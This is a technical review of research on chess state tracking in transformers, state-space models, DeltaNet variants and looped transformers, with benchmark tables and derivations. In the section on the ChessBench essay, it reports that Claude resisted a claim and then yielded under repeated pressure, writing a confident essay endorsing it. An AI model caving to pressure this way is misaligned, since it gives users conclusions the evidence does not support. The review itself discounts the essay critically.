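| 240–260 | 72.82% | 88.26% | 13.23% | 99.56% |
| 320–340 | 37.61% | 46.44% | 1.25% | 98.69% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% | 20.74% | 0.00% | 96.04% |
| 500–520 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 93.48% |

Exact-state accuracy falls to zero while more than nine labels in ten are still right. Between half-moves 80 and 100, the transformer makes at least one error in about one position in ten, and those positions have only about 1.1 wrong labels on average. Between half-moves 400 and 420, nearly every position contains an error, but only about three of the 75 labels are wrong. The model still has most of the board right at that point, though three errors can easily make some legal moves look illegal.

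Some of these errors don't concern the board. Gated DeltaNet's accuracy drops from 86.80% to 13.23% within about 80 half-moves. At that point, the positions it gets wrong have only 1.2 wrong labels on average. Walker and Lyons's breakdown of the results for full random games shows where most of those errors are.

| Part of the position exactly right | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
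| All 64 squares | 81.25% | 92.08% | 87.44% |
| Side to move, castling and en passant | 97.53% | 99.26% | 99.93% |
| Everything except the counters | 81.10% | 92.01% | 87.43% |
| Both counters | 84.85% | 86.99% | 65.92% |
| All 75 labels | 72.93% | 81.13% | 61.19% |

Gated DeltaNet has the lowest overall score because it miscounts the moves, but it tracks the board better than the transformer does. The move counters affect draws but not how the pieces can move, so the score without them is a better guide to whether a model could tell which moves are legal. Without the counters, the transformer is right 81.10% of the time in full random games, compared with 72.93% overall.

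The answer format probably explains much of the models' trouble with counting. The models choose each byte of a counter from 256 separate options, and training teaches them an option only when it is the right answer. Human games rarely reach move 150, so the models see few examples of numbers that high. Around half-move 510, the move number passes 255 and its second byte changes from 0 to 1. Hardly any training games last that long, and all the models score zero at that point.

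The rest of the decline involves the board. The transformer has to search a longer list of earlier tokens and handle unfamiliar distances between them. It uses rotary encoding, so untrained position vectors are not a cause. Mamba-3 neither searches earlier tokens nor depends on their numbered places, but its accuracy still falls to 88.99% between half-moves 160 and 180, so the extra updates and the strange board positions that random play produces must cause most of its decline. The transformer is nine points lower at the same stage. The extra searching may explain that gap, but so could a different way of handling the updates, and this experiment can't separate the two.

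Two limits apply to all of these comparisons. Walker and Lyons trained each final model once, so their confidence intervals cover the choice of test games but not variation between training runs. Small differences between designs may disappear if the models are retrained. They also point out that random play is only one kind of unfamiliar game. Games with many castling, promotion and en passant moves might expose other weaknesses.

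### Learning one length at a time

A model could avoid some of these problems if practice on short games also taught it to handle long ones. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this transfer occurs. Their task was simpler than chess: adding up a list of numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 5, the running totals for the list 2 1 0 3 4 are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0.

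For each setting, they searched for the smallest number of training lists from which a model could learn the task, counting a number as large enough if at least one of 15 training runs succeeded. In the version closest to Chess-World-Model, the model had to give the running total after every number in the list. The table shows the results for remainders after division by 5, for a six-layer transformer and a one-layer LSTM.

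| Training lists needed | Up to 5 numbers | Up to 20 numbers | Up to 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, all lists the same length | 528 | 9,200 | 20,800 |
| Transformer, lists of mixed lengths | 671 | 2 million | not learned |
| LSTM, all lists the same length | 95 | 39 | 31 |
| LSTM, lists of mixed lengths | 153 | 80 | 47 |

"Not learned" means about 16 million lists were not enough. The LSTM needed fewer lists as they got longer, since a longer list contains more running totals to learn from. The transformer needed more, and mixing lengths made the task far harder.

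To measure the transfer between lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (N_2 + N_3 + ... + N_L) / N_joint

N_n is the number of lists needed to train a model on length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to train one model on every length up to L. If a model learns a single rule that works at every length, joint training should need far fewer lists than separate training, and κ should be well above 1. The LSTM's κ was high in this version of the task. For transformers, κ was close to 1 or below it in every version. In the worst case it was 0.28, which means joint training took more than three times as much data as training a separate model for each length. The same pattern appeared when the task was to rearrange five objects.

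On lists twice as long as any in training, the transformers scored at or barely above chance in every setting, while the LSTM was usually perfect when it had learned to give running totals. The transformers followed the GPT-2 design, so untrained position vectors could explain much of this failure. Those vectors can't explain the low sharing factor, which was measured on lists no longer than those in training.

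Transformers do not necessarily need a separate method for every length of chess game. In a running total, one missed number makes every later total wrong, but a chess move changes only a few squares, and a transformer can often find what is on a square by looking up a single earlier move. Walker and Lyons's transformer also handled human games of many lengths almost perfectly. But it had about 680 million labelled positions to learn from, and the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues suggests why it might need so many. If training on short games helps little with long ones, accuracy should be worst at lengths that are rare in the training data, and the results on long random games fit that prediction.

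### General-purpose models given only the moves

General-purpose language models learn chess from whatever their training text contains, and nobody gives them the board after each move. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to Lichess through a program that sent it only a game header and the moves so far. The model could not reason before answering. It played several thousand moves without making an illegal one.

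The model came closest to an error because of the notation. Carlini's colleague castled kingside, written "O-O", and the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the colleague's move to queenside castling, "O-O-O". Adding a space after the move solved the problem. A tester who only counted errors might have recorded this as a failure to follow the game.

ChatGPT was less reliable in the same year. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that it consistently played legal chess for about 20 to 30 moves and then tended to break down. Many pieces have moved several times by that stage, so the model could have lost track of the position. The decline could also have occurred because the model was trained on far more openings than endgames.

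Carlini also tested whether the moves leading to a position affected the model's play. He took chess puzzles from real games and used a program to find a different, very implausible series of legal moves that led to the same position. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with these move histories. Carlini suggested that the odd moves had damaged the model's internal board state or led it to imitate weak players. Karvonen's later experiments with a skill vector support the second explanation, at least in part, but neither puzzle scores nor legal-move rates can distinguish between the two.

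A more direct test is to ask the model for the position. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025), which Walker and Lyons describe, gives a language model a list of moves and checks whether it can write the exact final position. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4o on the same task, using 10,000 Lichess games cut to between 5 and 50 moves and asking the model to convert each one to FEN.

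Harang and colleagues scored each answer by the moves its position allowed, because a board missing only a king can have 63 of 64 squares right and still not be a valid chess position. They generated random sequences of four moves that were legal on the model's board and estimated how often all four were also legal on the real one. The score averaged about 0.6 at 5 moves into the game and 0.015 at 50. If each of the four moves had the same chance of being legal, that chance would have fallen from about 88% to 35%.

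This is strong evidence that GPT-4o could not reliably write down a position after a long game, but it may exaggerate how much of the board the model had lost. If the FEN gives the wrong side to move, for example, hardly any sequence will be legal even when every piece is in the right place. The score is also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the probability of a legal next move stays near one. GPT-4o is more than two years old and is not a reasoning model, and Harang and colleagues warn that asking for intermediate steps could change the results substantially.

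### Late-2026 models with the board in view

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives autumn 2026 models only the moves. The best recent figures come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online leaderboard where every prompt includes the move history and the current position, shown both as FEN and as a text diagram. It records how often a model's first answer is legal. A model that gives an illegal move gets one more try and loses the game if that is illegal too.

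| Model | Released | Reasoning setting | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | medium | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | high | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | high | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | high | 62 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | none | 68 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | medium | 22 | 100.0% |
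| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none | 54 | 91.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | none | 118 | 99.6% |

The newest models almost always play legally, but even a low error rate adds up over a game. A model whose first attempts are legal 99.5% of the time would have about an 18% chance of at least one illegal first attempt in making 40 moves if errors were independent, and a smaller chance if they clustered. The samples for the latest models are small, and the leaderboard doesn't report results by game length.

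Reasoning clearly helped, raising GPT-5 from 91.2% to 100% and GPT-5.2 from 97.5% to 99.7%. The models in this test are given the board and don't have to work out the position from the moves, so the improvement must come from reading the board more carefully or applying the rules more reliably. Without reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did better than both, so newer models aren't always better at playing legally in a single step.

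Older results show the same thing more starkly. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested each model on 1,000 puzzles, with a complete text description of each board. GPT-4o gave an illegal move in 12.7% of them and Claude 3 Opus in 46.4%. Losing track of a long game can't explain these errors, because the descriptions included the position of every piece.

Some tests give models even more help. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 models played against an opponent that moved at random, and could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. A model that plays an illegal move right after seeing the list has failed to follow instructions, whatever it knows about the position.

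The strongest recent claim that language models lose track of the board rests on much weaker evidence. *ChessBench* (2026), an essay about a benchmark of the same name, concludes that frontier models fail to maintain an adequate internal model of the board. It calculates a "coherence" score by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move, and reports 0.915 for GPT-5.4 and 0.764 for Claude Fable 5. It also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%.

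That conclusion doesn't follow. A list of legal moves saves the model from both working out the position and applying the rules, and the essay concedes that the result doesn't show which of these was missing. It also doesn't say whether the models could see the board. The starting rate of 8% is suspiciously low, since several versions of Claude Opus play legally at least 88% of the time on the Lichess-rated leaderboard, even without reasoning. This suggests that the test's format caused much of the failure. Claude wrote the essay, and *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports that Claude first resisted the claim and then gave way under repeated pressure, so the essay's confidence isn't evidence beyond the benchmark results.

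### Telling a lost position from a misapplied rule

Whether a test can identify the cause of an illegal move depends on what the model receives and what it has to produce.

| Test | Given to the model | Required answer | What an error can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Moves only | Next move | Lost position, misapplied rule or slip of notation |
| Harang and colleagues | Moves only | Position as FEN | Lost position or failure to write it down correctly |
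| Walker and Lyons | Moves only | All 75 labels | Wrong position or counter |
| Lichess-rated leaderboard | Board and moves | Next move | Misread board or misapplied rule |
| *LLM Chess* | Board and legal moves on request | Next move | Failure to ask for help or to use it |

No single one of these tests can diagnose a general-purpose model's illegal moves, but a tester could combine them by giving the model the same games in three forms: the moves alone with a request for the next move, the moves alone with a request for the position, and the position with a request for the next move. If the model plays an illegal move in the first form, the tester can check whether that move would be legal on the board the model wrote down in the second. If it would be, the model has probably lost track of the position. If the written board is correct, the model has probably misapplied the rules. Balogh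 and Jelasity made a similar check on small chess models, using a probe instead of a written board.

The combined test still could not confirm that the board a model writes down is the one it used to choose its move. But running the test on games of 20, 40 and 80 moves would show which kind of error grows with length, without requiring access to the model's activations.

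## Writing the position down or carrying it forward

Mozer and colleagues see the upward flow of information in a transformer as the main obstacle to tracking a changing situation. If each new state depends on the last, the network has to compute it in a higher layer than the one before, and the lower layers of later tokens cannot access it. A fact can therefore become inaccessible to those lower layers long before the model runs out of layers.

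Their example is a 2025 conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user wrote that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. Asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, the model gave advice for a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, the model said it was highly likely, since most banks have one, especially those near good fishing water.

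Mozer and colleagues explain the mistake with experiments by Lepori and others on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the lower layers, and the river meaning became clear only in the upper ones. If that happens in the sixth layer, the first five layers at every later token still have the ambiguous word, and the link between banks and ATMs can shape the answer before the right meaning is available. The explanation is plausible but doesn't quite fit the conversation, because the model's first answer contained the words "river bank", which were available to every layer. The model also answered correctly on some attempts, and newer models make this mistake much less often.

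Mozer and colleagues grant that a transformer can often avoid the problem by retrieving what it needs from earlier input instead of tracking it. They also point out that a state can have separate parts. Moving a knight doesn't change where the rooks are, so the number of steps depends more on how often each piece has moved than on the length of the game. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found retrieval of this kind in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming. Given a text about objects going in and out of boxes, followed by a question about one box, the model combined the changes in parallel at the last token, once the question had identified the box, rather than building up that box's successive states layer by layer.

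### Printing a board every few moves

A model can also bring a deep result back to the first layer by writing it down. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, it could print the position:

r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3

Suppose the game continues f1b5 a7a6 b5a4 g8f6. The model needs only that line and these four half-moves to print the next one:

r1bqkb1r/1ppp1ppp/p1n2n2/4p3/B3P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 2 5

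The second line shows most of what the model needs to decide whether White can now castle with e1g1. The king is on e1, a rook is on h1, the squares between them are empty, and White still has the right to castle. The model must still check that no black piece attacks the king's path. If it had only the moves, it would also have to confirm that no move had started or ended on e1 or h1 and that the bishop and knight had left. By move 40, that means searching about 80 half-moves, while a model that prints a board every four half-moves never has to look back further than the last board.

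A single output token carries far too little information to describe a board, but a FEN spreads the description over dozens of tokens. These tokens all enter at the first layer, so the whole network can use them.

Theorists have proved that a transformer can compute more if it writes out intermediate steps. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer that answers at once can perform only as many steps in sequence as its depth allows, while one that first writes T tokens can perform about T. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input. The gain is small if the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, but if it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do anything that a machine with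 a fixed number of internal states can do, including tracking a chess position. Writing out the board every four half-moves is enough to make the number of written tokens grow in proportion to the length of the game. These results concern what a transformer can compute in principle, and a trained model may not learn to do it.

Writing the position down takes many tokens. In an example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the Qwen2.5 tokenizer splits one middlegame FEN into about 44 tokens. The table applies that figure to a game of 80 half-moves, whose moves take 160 tokens when each square name is one token.

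| A board after every | Boards | Extra tokens | Chance that all are right, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-move | 80 | 3,520 | 45% |
| 4 half-moves | 20 | 880 | 82% |
| 8 half-moves | 10 | 440 | 90% |

The last column makes frequent printing look worse than it is, because a board should be easier to get right after one move than after eight. But each new board is a copy of the last with a few changes, so a mistake on one square carries over to later boards. The format also makes mistakes easy, because the Qwen tokenizer merges some neighbouring pieces into single tokens, such as "PPP" and "RK", and the model has to add up letters and digits to find a square.

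*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that written workspaces grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences. In chess, the text would fill with old boards that differ from the latest one by only a few characters, and language models have trouble retrieving the newest of many similar entries. One advantage of printed boards over a record that the model overwrites is that the moves stay in the text, where the model can check them.

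### What writing gains in practice

Nobody seems to have tested a 2026 model on whole games with and without printed boards. *WMIP* (2026) shows the need for written steps outside chess. It gave 18 language models a starting state and a list of updates, and asked for the result without any written steps. Every model was less accurate on this task than on single-step arithmetic, and accuracy fell as the lists got longer.

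The best chess comparison of models with and without reasoning is *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), which is a year old. *ChessQA* asked models 3,500 questions about positions, usually supplying the board as a FEN. With reasoning, GPT-5's score rose from 44.0% to 79.3%, Claude Sonnet 4's rose about 10 percentage points to 51.8%, and DeepSeek V3.1's rose about 17 points to 56.4%. GPT-5's average answer grew from 1,236 tokens to 9,142. The prompts asked for a step-by-step explanation in both settings, so the comparison is between smaller and larger amounts of writing.

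Most of the questions involve tactics, evaluation or rules and do not require tracking a position. Only 300 give a FEN and up to 15 moves, then ask for the resulting FEN. These belong to a group of 1,100 questions on basic rules. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on that group, so it must have answered most of the 300 correctly.

Wen and colleagues also found that some wrong answers began with a misreading of the board, such as including a piece that wasn't there. When they added a list of all the pieces to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. The list repeats information already in the FEN, so the models benefited from seeing it in a more readable form. One task asks for exactly this list, but it makes up under 3% of the questions, too few to explain gains of nine and seven points.

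A model can write such a list itself. In a sample trace from *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), the model goes through the FEN rank by rank and names each white piece and its square. It then follows the diagonals of the bishop on e3, finding f4, g5 and h6 free and stopping at White's own knight on d4 and queen on d2. It chooses a move to f4 without checking whether the move would expose White's king, though the king is safe in this position.

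The best way to show a board depends on the model. In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better with a diagram made of ordinary letters than with one made of chess symbols, and another 6.7% better with a FEN. The format made little difference to Grok 3 Mini.

Even with a perfect record of the board, a model still has to apply the rules to work out which moves are legal. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option to request a list of legal moves, performance dropped by almost 30% for Grok 3 Mini and almost 10% for o4-mini. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained language models to choose good moves through trial and error, and the models made no meaningful progress unless the prompt listed the legal moves.

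### A board supplied from outside

A separate program can also track the position and give it to the language model before each move. The strongest system of this kind is Queen, from Princeton (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*). It connects SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, to a neural network from the chess engine Leela. Leela's network reads a FEN and produces a vector for each of the 64 squares, and extra attention layers let the language model consult those vectors at every token it writes.

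Queen's estimated rating is 2697 on the Lichess scale, based on 32 games against chess engines. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 on the same test, and the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Without Leela's network, Queen's rating was 514.

The ratings of 2697 and 514 come from different stages of training, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of losing the board. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network from an early version of Queen, which scored 1782 with it. Later training raised the score by another 915 points, to 2697. The version without the network also still had the board, as a text list with entries such as "White King: e1". The test assigns 514 to a model that loses every game, so that rating doesn't measure how badly the model played.

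A test on 1,000 puzzles gives a better measure. With Leela's network, the early version avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.7% without the network. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept the network but skipped the training that teaches the language model to read it, the figure was 1.3%.

The drop shows that this language model plays far better with a strong chess network's analysis of the position than with the position as text. It doesn't measure how well the model tracks a position, because both versions received the current board. Another model in the same test, C1-4B, also received the current board but lost all 32 games. Its prompt includes the FEN, the squares of the pieces and the legal moves, according to UofTCSSLab's *C1 4B*.

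The questions used to train Queen are much better evidence about tracking. Many give a position and one to eight further moves, and ask about the board after those moves. Leela's network receives only the starting position, so the language model has to apply the moves.

| Held-out questions | Current position | After 1–8 more moves |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces are | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Legal moves, captures, checks and attacks | 98.97% | 96.07% |

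Updating a correct board over a few moves therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but applying the rules to the updated board was somewhat harder. Accuracy also depended on the language model. With Gemma 3 in place of SmolLM3, it was 79.78% on the hardest questions, those about legal moves and attacks after further moves.

These results support printing a board every few moves, since they show that a small model can learn to handle the few moves between boards. But most of the questions cover only part of the board, and the starting position is always correct, whereas a model that relied on its own printed boards would sometimes start from a wrong one.

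### Why simple recurrence is not enough

The alternative to writing the position down is to keep a record inside the network and update it at every token. State-space models do this with the rule

h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i

where h_i is the record after token i and x_i is the layer's input at that token. The matrix A_i determines what happens to the old record, and B_i what the new token adds.

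Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known versions, S4 and the original Mamba, have the same theoretical limit as transformers, even though updating a record at each token looks like state tracking by definition. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every token. In the original Mamba, A_i depends on the token, but it is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the record separately.

Suppose the record has one slot for g1 and another for f3. The move g1f3 should transfer the contents of the first slot to the second, but a diagonal matrix can only rescale each slot in place. Applying many such matrices in a row just multiplies each slot by a series of numbers, which a shallow circuit can do all at once. The record therefore doesn't let the model exceed the limit on constant-depth circuits (the class TC0). In the experiments, S4 and Mamba, like transformers, needed more layers for longer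 lists of permutations, though often fewer than a transformer needed.

Merrill and colleagues give two changes that remove the limit. The first applies a nonlinear function at every update, for example keeping only the sign of each number. This produces a traditional recurrent network, which is hard to train in parallel because each update can't start until the previous one finishes. The second uses a full matrix A_i that depends on the token, so that numbers can move between slots. Computers can multiply these matrices in neighbouring groups, as in an associative scan, so training stays parallel. Both kinds of model learned all the permutation tasks with one layer at every length tested.

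A full matrix for every token is expensive. DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, uses a cheaper one, which *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) writes as

A = I − β k kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector computed from the token, and β sets the strength of the update. If k = (1, −1)/√2 over the slots g1 and f3, then β = 1 leaves both slots holding the average of their contents, which erases the information about which piece was where. Setting β = 2 instead swaps their contents exactly.

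The original DeltaNet could not perform the exchange because it kept β between 0 and 1. One eigenvalue of A is 1 − β, and an exchange needs it to be −1, so β must be 2. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* credits earlier work by Grazzi and others with showing that the wider range lets a model track permutations.

An ordinary chess move then takes two updates. The first, with β = 1 and k pointing at f3, clears that slot, which also removes any captured piece. The second exchanges the contents of g1 and f3, which puts the knight on f3 and leaves g1 empty. DeltaProduct, an extension of DeltaNet, applies several updates per token, so a single layer could do this. Castling is harder, because e1g1 moves a rook only if the piece on e1 is a king, and A depends on the layer's input at that token, not on the record's contents.

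The range of β affects whether a model can track even the side to move, which depends on whether the number of half-moves is odd or even. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof that linear recurrent models with limited precision cannot distinguish odd from even over unlimited lengths if all their eigenvalues are positive. The restriction is not absolute, since *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a model without negative eigenvalues that recognises any number of repetitions of "abab", although its matrices do not have DeltaNet's form.

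A model that can represent an update may still fail to learn it. *M²RNN* (2026) trained several recurrent models to track the order of three objects over 128 steps and tested them on up to 512. Gated DeltaNet failed to learn the task even with the wider range, and DeltaProduct learned it but did not generalize well to longer sequences. Recurrent networks with a nonlinear update did better. Success at this task is an imperfect guide to chess, however, since a two-layer Gated DeltaNet reproduced nearly every position in human games when Walker and Lyons trained it on correct boards.

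A fixed-size record also can't hold everything in a long text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine recurrent layers with attention. In chess, such a hybrid could keep a compact board state in its recurrent layers and use attention to look up earlier moves.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer gains depth by running the same block of layers several times before it answers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can perform in n loops any deterministic computation that a transformer can perform by writing n steps. But Mozer and colleagues point out that looping only raises the depth limit, because all the tokens still go through each loop together.

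Developers can avoid a fixed limit by running more loops on longer inputs. Jung, Jung and colleagues tested this in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (November 2026). Their models read which of five people held which coloured ball, then a list of swaps, and had to name each ball's final owner. Training used 2 to 10 swaps, with one loop per swap, and gave only the final owners as the correct answer.

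| All five balls right | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 layer, width 128 | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Looped, 4 layers, width 256 | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers, width 256 | 38.1% | 0.0% | about 0% |

The 12-layer model has more parameters than the four-layer looped model but does much less computation on long lists. For 30 swaps, the looped model runs 120 layers. The 12-layer model probably had enough depth, since an associative scan needs only six rounds for 40 swaps. It seems to have failed because it learned a method that worked only at the lengths it trained on.

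The looped model's success also depended on the input format. The results in the table come from models that received each swap as a single token with no marker of its place in the list. When Jung and colleagues added standard position markers, the smaller looped model's score on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. When they also wrote each swap as several word tokens, the score fell to 0.3%.

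Extra loops helped only up to a point. A two-layer looped model scored 20.0% on 20 to 40 swaps with one loop per swap, 29.4% with a quarter more loops, and 24.4% with three times as many. On 40 to 80 swaps, all the models tested did about as well as guessing.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined why looped transformers fail at such lengths. In their main task, a model starts from one entity in a network of facts and follows a list of relations, each leading to another entity. They trained two looped designs on up to 11 steps. They found that one keeps the current entity in the vector for the final token and replaces it on each loop, while its attention moves along the list one relation at a time. The other writes each new entity into the vector for the relation that led to it, so the results spread along the list.

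The design that replaces the current entity comes close to updating a single record, but it makes the updates over repeated loops through a finished list rather than as new tokens arrive. Its record deteriorates on long lists. With a 30-token input, it got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When Liang and colleagues replaced its record with one from the same point in a 20-token version of the list, accuracy rose to 83.6%.

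In the other design, a stored entity can remain readable after the model can no longer use it effectively. After extra loops, the researchers could still identify one stored entity correctly 96.9% of the time, but the average probability that the model gave to the correct next entity had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular direction to the stored vector raised that probability to 0.698. Similarly, a chess model's record of a knight on f3 could remain readable after the model can no longer use it effectively.

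Both designs rarely recovered from mistakes. Liang and colleagues write the chance that all K steps are right as

S_K = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) ... (1 − h_K)

where h_k is the chance of an error at step k if all the earlier steps were right. With a constant error rate of 1%, about 67% of runs are still correct after 40 steps and 45% after 80. The decline is steeper if the error rate rises with length, as it seems to in these models. The same formula applies to a chain of printed boards if the model never checks them against the moves.

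However, a model can answer correctly without getting every intermediate state right. In one of their other tasks, a model repeatedly multiplies a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. When M is 50, different intermediate numbers can lead to the same final answer, and models often answered correctly although the researchers could not recover the early numbers from the models' activations. Chess allows similar shortcuts. Once a knight has been captured, the squares it visited no longer affect the position, so a model that works backwards from the end of the game can ignore them.

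None of these looped models carries a state forward indefinitely as new tokens arrive. Mozer and colleagues argue that this requires passing information from the deep layers at one token to the shallow layers at the next. Training such a model is much slower because it must process the text in order rather than all the tokens at once. They suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding the feedback later, or passing a record forward only once per block of text. In chess, a block could be a few moves long, and the record would serve the same purpose as a printed FEN without using any tokens.
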